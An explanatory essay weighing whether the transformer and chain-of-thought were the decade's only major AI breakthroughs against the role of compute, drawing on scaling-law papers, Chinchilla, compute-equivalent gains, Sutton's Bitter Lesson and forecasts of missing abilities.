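# Were the transformer and chain-of-thought the only major AI breakthroughs of the last decade, and how much was compute?

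## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

In 2016 most AI programs did a single task, such as labelling photographs, translating or playing Go. By late 2026 a single language model, a program that predicts and produces text, could write software, search the web and help prove conjectures that had been open for more than a century. Researchers disagree about what caused this change. One view is that most of the progress came from compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, and that the period produced only two major ideas. These are the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and chain-of-thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.

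People make this claim in a strict form and a looser one. In the strict form, the transformer and chain-of-thought are the only major conceptual breakthroughs since about 2016, and everything else was refinement or more compute. In the looser form, compute was necessary for the decade's progress but not sufficient, and a few ideas made it usable. A third idea of the same size would refute the strict form, but the looser form allows for a third or a fourth, which makes it less informative until someone specifies how many ideas count as a few.

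Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, came close to the strict form of the claim in Bankless' *The Scaling Era of AI is Here*. He said training compute was growing about fourfold a year, named the transformer as a breakthrough, and described what companies have done since as small improvements. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander counts three landmarks since 2016: the transformer, chain-of-thought, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The researcher Jack Morris lists the same three in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. The strict form is false if RLHF belongs on the list.

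The main dates are undisputed. Huxiu's *人工智能八十年进化史* (2026) and Mucci, Finio and Downie's *The history of AI* (2024) cover most of the systems up to ChatGPT. Software developer Simon Willison's *2025* (2025) gives dates for the reasoning models, and his talk *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026) places a turning point for coding agents in November 2025. The last entry comes from VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

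- 2012: AlexNet (image recognition)
- 2016: AlphaGo (the board game Go)
- 2017: the transformer
- 2018: GPT-1 and BERT (early transformer language models)
- 2020: GPT-3
- 2022: chain-of-thought prompting, InstructGPT, ChatGPT
- September 2024: o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model)
- Early 2025: o3 and o4-mini
- November 2025: the turning point for coding agents
- November 2026: a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with the help of AI

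### What happened, what caused it, and what follows

The claim runs together three questions. What happened is mostly a matter of record: which ideas developers adopted, when, and how fast compute grew.

The cause of the progress is harder to establish, because we can't observe how much would have happened without a given idea or without the extra compute. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and doubt that benchmark curves can settle it. Their doubt seems right, because scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, rise in much the same way whichever cause is at work. Experiments that run old and new methods on equal compute provide better evidence.

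People who tell nearly the same history still disagree about the future. Alexander starts from the transformer's age, which is nine years. By Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a thing will last about as long again as it already has, the wait for an equally revolutionary successor should be about nine more years. Alexander also puts a 25% chance on its arriving within three. (This follows if the chance of waiting another *x* years after *a* years is *a*/(*a* + *x*), which falls to three quarters when *x* is a third of *a*.) Patel interviewed Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company that aims to automate work, in *AGI is still 30 years away*. Besiroglu saw roughly one big new ability every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute. But they estimated that the world economy could afford only three or four more orders of magnitude before the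 cost became a sizeable share of world output. Erdil therefore expected AI able to do literally everything a remote worker does around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner. The forecasts differ because Alexander counts years, while Erdil and Besiroglu count compute and think several abilities are still missing. Neither difference concerns the past, so a verdict on the last decade would not by itself settle which forecast is right.

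### Training, compute and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. They usually start at random values. In training, a computer feeds the network an example, such as the opening of a sentence, measures how far the network's prediction of the next word misses, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the miss smaller. Then it does the same with the next example, over billions or trillions of words. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

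Training a model consists of additions and multiplications. Their total number is the training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The totals for large models have more than twenty digits, so researchers usually compare them by order of magnitude.

Loss measures how far off a model's predictions are. For text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over many words. The loss on a word is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 2.30 if the model gave it one tenth. Lower is better, but loss can't reach zero because no one can always predict the next word. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the lowest achievable loss in its experiments at 1.9. Loss falls smoothly enough with scale that researchers can fit scaling laws, which are formulas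 that predict loss from compute, model size and amount of data. Loss doesn't precisely indicate how well a model performs any particular skill, so researchers also use benchmarks.

Developers train a language model in stages. Pre-training, the first and broadest, teaches it to predict the next word across a very large collection of text. Post-training is all later training, using examples, human preferences or rewards. For a long time it took little compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that such additional training typically used less than 1% of the original compute. That has since changed. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a 2025 review, quoted in Willison (2025), that reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers, such as those to mathematics and programming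 puzzles, had become a major new stage of training.

### The LSTM, the transformer and chain-of-thought

Before 2017, the leading design for text was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It is a type of recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Information that doesn't fit in that memory is lost. Each step has to wait for the one before it, so it is hard to split the work on a single text across many processors.

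The transformer replaces the running memory with attention, a mechanism that lets every position in a text draw directly on every earlier one. Training can also handle all positions in parallel. In *Learning Powerful Models*, Kaiser (2025), one of the transformer's inventors, compares a recurrent network to a snail with a fixed amount of room in its stomach, and a transformer to a snail that packs each word onto its shell and can look back at all of them. TheSequence's *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning* (2026) points out that almost every frontier model of 2026 still contains a transformer.

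Chain-of-thought changes what a model writes without changing the network's design. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* (2024) compares it to adding two 20-digit numbers, which people can't do at a glance but can do column by column on paper. A model that writes out its steps can likewise build on what it has already written. Researchers at Google showed in 2022 that a suitable prompt was enough to make a model do this. Developers of reasoning models, of which o1 was OpenAI's first, go further by using reinforcement learning to make them produce long and useful chains of thought. "Chain-of-thought" can therefore refer to the prompting method from 2022 or the training method from 2024. Lists that date it to 2024, as Alexander's does, mean the training method.

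### Necessary and sufficient

Compute can be necessary for today's systems without being sufficient. It was necessary if today's ideas could not have produced those systems on 2016 compute budgets, and insufficient if today's budgets would not have been enough without ideas developed since 2016.

School arithmetic is a case where both look true. Between GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5, Kaiser recalls, OpenAI's models solved about 35% of the word problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of roughly sixth-grade mathematics. The trend suggested that reaching 60% would take a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters, around a thousand times as many as GPT-3 had, and the internet did not hold enough text to train one, so OpenAI turned to reasoning models. But reasoning training has to start from a large pre-trained model that can already reason to some extent, and the earlier compute had gone into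 producing that model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, adds that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor.

Kaiser's figure is an extrapolation, though, and it is evidence only against relying on larger models of the same kind. There were other ways to improve at mathematics. Davidson and colleagues examined a method in which a second model, the verifier, rates 100 candidate solutions and submits the best. They estimated that, on one mathematics benchmark, this helped as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold. So models needed something besides size, but this doesn't show that they needed chain-of-thought in particular.

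### Compute-equivalent gain

That "26 times" is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. This measure lets us compare ideas that otherwise have little in common. If the old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new method needs 10^21, the gain is 10^22 / 10^21 = 10.

Davidson and colleagues measure an improvement by comparing two models trained with the same compute, *C*. One is trained without the improvement, as efficiently as possible, and the other is trained with it and performs better. They then estimate *C′*, the compute the old method would need to match the better model, and the gain is *C′*/*C*. Estimating *C′* is hard because often nobody has trained the larger model of the old kind. They worked from published results and ran no experiments, so many of their figures are lower bounds.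 For example, if a small model with the improvement beats a published model that took 20 times the compute without it, the gain is more than 20.

In the simplest case, the gain is the same at every level of compute. A gain of 10 then means that the new method does with 10^19 FLOP what the old one did with 10^20, and with 10^23 what the old one did with 10^24. On a graph of performance against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the whole line shifts left by the same distance. Epoch AI calls the gain times the actual compute "effective compute", so 10^21 FLOP with the new method is equivalent to 10^22 with the old. Gundlach and colleagues write the general case as a function *f*(*C*), where the new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the old method with compute *C*. The gain is constant if *f*(*C*) is the same for every *C*, but it can also vary with *C*. Davidson (2026), in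 *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design with a gain of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25.

Gains also depend on the task. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 9 from chain-of-thought prompting on many benchmarks. For InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF, they found a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks. Quoting only the 3,900 figure therefore exaggerates RLHF's overall benefit.

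### Three tests of a major breakthrough

"Major conceptual breakthrough" has no agreed meaning, and much of the disagreement over which advances qualify comes from people using different definitions. Three tests cover most of what they seem to mean.

The gain test requires a large compute-equivalent gain. Any threshold is arbitrary, but tenfold is a reasonable starting point. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year in the compute used to train notable models, and at that rate a tenfold gain equals about twenty months of compute growth.

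An idea passes the scaling test if it gave developers a new quantity they could keep increasing with continuing returns. The transformer let them spread training over far more processors, and so build much larger models. With reasoning models, they could also increase the length of the chain of thought and the amount of reinforcement learning used to train it. According to Astral Codex Ten, new paradigms have mainly helped in the past by letting scaling continue after an older approach had stopped turning scale into results efficiently.

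The timing test is whether competent researchers would soon have reached the idea anyway. If three other groups were six months behind, the discoverers made little difference to history, even though the idea itself may have been indispensable. This is the hardest test to apply. Morris argues in Freethink that the mechanisms behind all the recent breakthroughs arguably existed by the 1990s, which would suggest that ideas were never scarce. Besiroglu's remarks to Patel suggest that hindsight can mislead here. A reasoning model looks easy to build now, but building one in 2015 would have looked "insurmountable" because the large pre-trained models, the data and the hardware were all missing. A working method can come decades after the mechanism behind it, and deciding which of the two was the idea takes some judgement.

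The tests can disagree. When Gundlach and colleagues broke down the gains in pre-training up to 2023, the transformer came first by a wide margin. The second-largest gain, 3.7 times, came from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which corrected developers' practice of building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The top two by pre-training gains would therefore be the transformer and Chinchilla, without chain-of-thought, which comes in after pre-training. But Chinchilla only rebalanced model size and training text, which developers were already scaling, so it does poorly on the scaling test, and its 3.7 times gain also falls short of a threshold of ten.

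Reasoning training is nearly the opposite case. It clearly gave developers something new to scale, but the size of its gain is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts the gain between 1 and 100 on the benchmarks it examined, with a central estimate of about 10. There is also little evidence on whether anyone else was about to have the idea. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to o1 within months, but this is weak evidence because DeepSeek already knew that it could be done and may have learned in part from the outputs of existing models.

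## The view that compute did most of the work

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, set out this view in a document he called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He dates it to 2017, though he also remembers that OpenAI's GPT-1 had just come out, which would make it mid-2018. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still believed it. The hypothesis is that clever techniques and new methods matter very little, and that progress depends on a short list of things:

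1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, and above all its breadth
4. the length of training
5. an objective (the score that training tries to improve) that keeps working at any scale
6. and 7. normalization and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable so that more compute doesn't cause breakdowns

Compute is only one item on this list. The quantity of data and the length of training are mostly ways of using compute, but people had to work out how to meet the other conditions. Amodei gives the breadth of the data as an example. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction didn't help much with other kinds of text. Skills started to carry over only with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broader collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

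These conditions make the hypothesis more believable but also harder to refute, because a defender can say that almost any successful idea meets one of them. The transformer isn't on the list, for instance, but one could argue that it only made compute more effective. The hypothesis does rule out the need for a special method for each ability. Amodei recalls that some researchers at the time treated reasoning as a separate problem from language. He now regards reinforcement learning as another objective that scales as pre-training does.

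The best-known argument similar to this hypothesis is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have beaten, by a large margin, methods built on human knowledge of the problem. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who assume that their compute will stay the same have good reason to build in what they know, because it helps immediately. But far more compute becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes, and the built-in knowledge tends to make that compute harder to use.

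Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About 20 years later, Go programs also succeeded through search, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with neural networks that learn which features to detect.

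Ideas can still be necessary on this view. Search and learning, the two methods that Sutton thinks can scale without limit, are themselves ideas. He writes that in speech recognition, computing power grew enormously and researchers also found "a means" of putting it to use. People who stress compute and people who stress ideas could both accept that account, but they disagree about how hard the means was to find.

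### How fast compute has grown

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. It has doubled every 5.2 months and risen roughly 10,000-fold in all.

Most of the growth in training compute came from companies spending more money, and less of it from falling prices, the cause that Sutton stressed. The cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate.

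The following estimates come from Epoch AI's table of notable models.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 |
| GNMT (Google's translation system) | 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 |
| The original transformer | 2017 | 7.4 × 10^18 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

Grok 4 used about 76,000 times as much compute as GNMT, the largest run in the table as of 2016. It used about a billion times as much as AlexNet, but that comparison includes growth from before 2016.

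The original transformer does not fit the trend. Google trained it with roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train GNMT the year before, so the researchers did not need a record-breaking training run to show that the design worked. The comparison leaves out any compute they used for experiments along the way.

### What scaling laws measure

The best evidence that performance improved as compute grew comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting it. This means that each doubling of one of these factors cut the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the number of parameters cut it by about 5%, and using ten times the compute,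 allocated efficiently, cut it by about 11%. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude.

Kaplan and colleagues also changed the proportions of the network while holding the number of parameters fixed, and found that varying the ratio of width to depth 40-fold had only a slight effect on loss. This is some of the strongest evidence for the compute view, because it suggests that many design decisions that look important hardly matter compared with size. However, the result covers only transformers of different shapes, so it doesn't show how transformers compare with other architectures.

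Two years later a team at DeepMind fitted a formula that has since become standard. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the loss as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the lowest achievable loss. *A*/*N*^α is a penalty for the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^β is a penalty for the limited amount of training. Researchers find *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β by fitting the formula to the losses of models they have trained. If α is 0.35, doubling the model removes about 22% of the size penalty. The next doubling removes 22% of what remains, so each step costs twice as much as the last and gains less.

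### Dividing compute between model size and data

Training a model takes roughly 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. So with a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text.

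Compute is best divided when moving a little from model size to data, or back, no longer lowers the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β. If the exponents are equal, the two penalties are also equal, and both *N* and *D* should grow with the square root of compute.

Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, had a compute budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that if both exponents are about 0.35 and *B* is about 2.85 times *A*, the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter. The budget then equals 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*², so the model should have about 69 billion parameters and train on about 1.4 trillion tokens. If a developer instead makes the model four times larger and trains it on a quarter of the text, the compute is the same. The size penalty falls by 38%, but the data penalty rises by 62%.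 The two penalties were equal to begin with, so their sum rises by 12%. DeepMind made a similar choice with Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens.

It had followed the advice of the time. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best model size grows as *C*^0.73 and the data only as *C*^0.27, where *C* is compute. By that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about 3.2 times. For ten times the compute of the 69-billion-parameter model above, Kaplan's rule gives about 380 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens, and Hoffmann's gives about 220 billion and 4.4 trillion.

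Hoffmann and colleagues based their rule on more than 400 models. They estimated the best division of compute between model size and training data in three ways: by taking the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute, by comparing models of different sizes on nine fixed budgets, and by fitting the formula. These methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. To test the prediction, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on Gopher's compute budget. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the new division, because the team also changed the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters), the way of splitting text into tokens and the mix of training data, and it involves only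 two large runs.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each stage of training. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made shorter training look less effective than it was. Most of the Kaplan team's models were also much smaller. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) offers another explanation, which is that Kaplan's team had left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. These make up a large share of a small model. The later study left the same parameters out of Chinchilla's formula, simulated models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used, and got an exponent close to 0.73. The disagreement may therefore have come largely from how the teams counted parameters, and from extending a trend in small models to large ones.

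The best ratio can also differ from 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites work in which better data lowered it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls 20 an empirical calibration and notes that developers now often train on far more text than the rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The episode poses a problem for the simplest version of the compute view, because DeepMind got a clearly better model from the same compute, mainly by correcting a mistake about how to allocate it.

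### Dividing the credit statistically

Scaling laws come from controlled experiments with one training recipe, but researchers can also estimate how much of the difference between the models companies have released is explained by compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) does this for 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to estimate how the odds of a correct answer depended on training compute, release period and developer. The release period stands for progress that all developers shared, and the developer stands for private methods, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remaining differences were particular to individual models.

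Compute explained only 32% of the variation across all the models and 45% among major developers, but Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The best model in the earliest period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. That is a rise of 2.5 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole rise. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developers' methods added 0.3, but these gains were reduced by 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for an OpenAI model with so much compute.

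The result depends heavily on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates for closed models, and their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, some 5,000 times Llama 2's. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^26, or about 260 times Llama 2's. With Epoch's figure and the regression's coefficient of 0.79 for each tenfold increase, compute contributes about 1.9 of the 2.5, which is most of the improvement instead of all of it. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute came from their main source of outside estimates, compute was still the largest cause of progress at the frontier.

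Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Shared progress over the period was worth as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th.

Some of what the study counts as method may really be compute used elsewhere. A developer can improve a small model by training it on the outputs of a large one, and the regression attributes the improvement to the developer and doesn't count the compute used to train the large model. The compute variable has the opposite problem. Mertens and colleagues calculate it as 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, so a company that collects ten times as much text and trains on all of it appears only to have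 used ten times the compute.

The choice of models is a larger problem for the question of the two breakthroughs. The sample starts more than five years after the transformer appeared, when developers had long since adopted it. It also leaves out reasoning models, because the data don't include the compute they use while answering. With ten of them added, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. The regression therefore measures the effect of compute between the two breakthroughs, so it can't show how much either one contributed.

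### What a scaling law leaves out

Scaling laws have the same limitation. Each describes how one fixed method improves with more compute, and a different method has a different curve. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text. The LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but they fell behind on later words, where there was more to remember. A scaling law fitted to LSTMs in 2016 could have predicted the performance of larger LSTMs, but not of transformers.

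A scaling law can also fail for the method it describes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models, since the slope differs from one experimental regime to another. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory of why their laws held, and so no good way of telling when to trust them. They calculated that their own laws had to break down at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Their recipe increased data so slowly that, beyond that point, the predicted loss would be lower than that much data could achieve. Grok 4 used almost 600 times that much compute. Developers could go so far past the limit partly because they had dropped the recipe and were using much more text.

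Grok 4 itself gives reason not to credit compute with too much. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news site Transformer, reports that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked other companies' improvements in method. One model proves little, but a trend fitted to many models can hide cases like this.

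Defenders of the compute view can reasonably reply that a smooth trend can continue through a series of methods, even if each one eventually stops improving. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar comparison with the economy, whose steady growth does not reveal the particular technologies behind it. Sutton's history also fits this view, since researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision did find methods that could use the new compute. On this view, if Google had not published the transformer in 2017, the growing rewards for using large amounts of compute would soon have led somebody to a design that did the same job.

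That may be right, but it is a different claim, namely that the ideas were necessary but were bound to come. The timing test is the way to assess it. Scaling laws and regressions can't settle it, because they include no case in which the transformer arrived late. Sutton's history is better evidence, although he chose four fields in which a suitable method was eventually found. Even in those fields, the delay could be long. Go took about 20 years longer than chess, and his essay doesn't establish how much of that time researchers were waiting for compute and how much for an idea.

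## The view that a few ideas made compute usable

In May 2026 Scott Alexander listed, in Astral Codex Ten, what he sees as the landmark discoveries on the way to today's language models:

- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron (a network whose artificial neurons sit in layers, each feeding the next)
- 2010: modern deep learning (networks with many layers, trained on a lot of data)
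- 2017: the transformer and the large language model
- 2022: RLHF and chatbots
- 2024: chain-of-thought and test-time compute (the compute a model uses while answering)

Alexander argues that a new method lets scaling continue when the old one yields less. As long as language models still improve with scale, he says, AI companies won't risk much on anything else. If the improvement stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried proposals they already had, and then scaling would resume where it left off. He also thinks the next method would produce results sooner than the transformer did. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of those years scaling up, and they wouldn't have to do that again.

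The pattern fits two of his three recent landmarks. Transformers kept improving on long passages where LSTMs fell behind, and OpenAI turned to reasoning models when larger models no longer seemed a practical way to improve at arithmetic. RLHF fits poorly, because pre-training was still producing gains in 2022. The claim that proposals are already available is harder to accept, since nobody can know beforehand that one of them will work.

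Ege Erdil holds a version of this view in which ideas depend more on compute. In a March 2025 podcast with Barnett, recorded when both worked at Epoch AI, he said that GPT-6, 7 or 8 would probably not overcome the remaining obstacles through size alone. He expected people to find something new to do as compute grew, and then to put more resources into it. If he is right, a shortage of compute would delay the ideas too.

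### One new ability for every three orders of magnitude

A month later, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu began their argument to Patel by counting the abilities AI had gained. Besiroglu named three: complex games such as Go, chess and Dota (a team video game); sophisticated language; and abstract reasoning, along with coding and perhaps mathematics. Training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over the same period, or about three for each ability. He suggested that, to do remote work, models might still need coherence over very long tasks, agency (the capacity to pursue a goal without supervision) and a full understanding of images and sound. At three orders of magnitude each, these would take nine more, well beyond the three or four he thought the world economy could afford.

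Matthew Barnett suggested to Erdil that if AI had solved three domains in about ten years and only three or four remained, the rest might take 10 to 15 years. Erdil replied that solving the first three had taken nine orders of magnitude more compute, and that compute couldn't keep growing at that pace. Barnett conceded that this was a very good point.

If *k* abilities arrived over nine orders of magnitude of compute and *m* are still missing, then at the same rate developers need 9*m*/*k* more orders. If three have arrived and three are missing, they need nine more orders than Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5 × 10^35. Epoch AI estimates that communication delays would cap training runs on modern hardware at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. On these assumptions, the final run would be out of reach even for a developer who could pay for it.

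The result depends on how one counts past abilities. Leaving out games, because language models didn't grow out of game-playing programs, gives two. Splitting Besiroglu's list into board games, video games, language, reasoning, coding and mathematics gives six. The last column of the table assumes that abilities arrive at random at a constant average rate per order of magnitude (a Poisson process), with 3.5 orders left.

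| Past abilities | Orders per ability | New abilities from 3–4 more orders | Orders needed for three more | Chance of at least three more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.7–0.9 | 13.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.0–1.3 | 9 | 11% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.0–2.7 | 4.5 | 41% |

Counting six past abilities makes the outlook much better, but only if the list of missing abilities stays at three. Anyone who splits the past that finely should split the future the same way. If six abilities are also missing, developers again need nine orders of magnitude of compute, and the chance of getting all six from 3.5 orders is about 3%. The ratio of missing abilities to past ones therefore matters more than either number. At the old rate, four orders would be enough only if there are fewer than half as many missing abilities as past ones.

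Erdil suspects that the list of what is still missing is longer than it looks. He told Barnett that people could also have said in 2010 that only one or two things were left to figure out. Some had expected a model that could answer common-sense questions about moving objects around to transform the economy. As models got better at such questions, their other weaknesses became more noticeable. This is a fair reason to be wary of short lists, but it gives no way to estimate how long the true list is.

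The starting date matters less. Besiroglu spoke of ten years of growth but measured from AlexNet, which is from 2012. Grok 4 used 9.0 orders of magnitude more compute than AlexNet and 4.9 orders more than GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system. AlphaGo had already shown by 2016 what programs could do at games, so counting from that year leaves two new abilities over 4.9 orders, or about 2.5 orders for each ability.

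Erdil and Besiroglu also seem roughly right about how much growth is left. Epoch AI thinks a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will likely be possible by 2030, with power as the first limit. That is 400 times Grok 4's compute, or 2.6 orders of magnitude more. There are signs that growth will slow. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the rate at which training runs have grown. Developers can expand training runs faster than chip production grows by taking a larger share of the chips, but not indefinitely.

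The forecast of decades depends on growth in compute slowing down. If one ability arrived every three years, the three missing ones would all arrive by about 2034. But if compute grew fivefold a year, developers would use up three or four orders of magnitude by around 2030. If spending then levelled off and chips kept improving by 49% a year per dollar, each further order of magnitude would take almost six years, and the second of the three missing abilities would arrive in the 2040s.

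In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) also bases his forecast on the compute needed to run AI workers, which he expects to be at least as much as human brains use for the same work. He calculates that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year on data centres could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. This estimate doesn't depend on the count of abilities, but it has other weak points, such as the figure for how much a brain computes.

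### Ideas and abilities are different counts

Besiroglu's three are abilities that AI systems gained, while the two in the two-breakthrough claim, the transformer and chain-of-thought, are methods. Alexander's list mixes abilities and methods, pairing the transformer with the language model and RLHF with the chatbot. Besiroglu uses "unlock" for the ability gained, but the word is more useful for the idea that lets extra compute produce an ability it did not produce before.

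The two counts differ because the ideas and abilities did not match one to one. The transformer made large language models practical, and developers also built reasoning models on it. Reasoning required at least a large pre-trained model, written-out steps and reinforcement learning. Game-playing came from a different line of work. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate expert players and then had it play millions of games against itself, and neither step needed a transformer or a chain of thought.

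An ability can also arrive without any new idea. GPT-3 could do simple tasks after seeing a few examples, though it was basically just a scaled-up GPT-2, as former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner notes in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a June 2024 essay in Situational Awareness. Conversely, the idea behind Chinchilla saved a good deal of compute but brought no ability that anyone would put on Besiroglu's list.

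So the third ability on Besiroglu's list doesn't refute the claim that there were only two breakthroughs, although self-play in games might count as another. If three abilities are still missing, they won't necessarily require three new ideas. One idea might supply all of them, or more compute might supply one of them without a new idea.

### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner's essay is more optimistic about what is missing. He argues that models learn far more in pre-training than they show, because developers "hobble" them in obvious ways, and that small changes, which he calls "unhobbling", can release the rest. For example, models once had to answer hard mathematics problems immediately. Chain-of-thought prompting let them work through the steps first, which he estimates was equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning.

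His best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates models. On its set of agentic tasks, the GPT-4 base model alone succeeded 5% of the time. The version that OpenAI had post-trained for release succeeded 20% of the time, and better post-training, tools and scaffolding raised the rate to nearly 40%. Scaffolding is software around a model that, for example, has it plan, try several solutions and criticise them. The base model was the same throughout, so more pre-training can't explain the rise.

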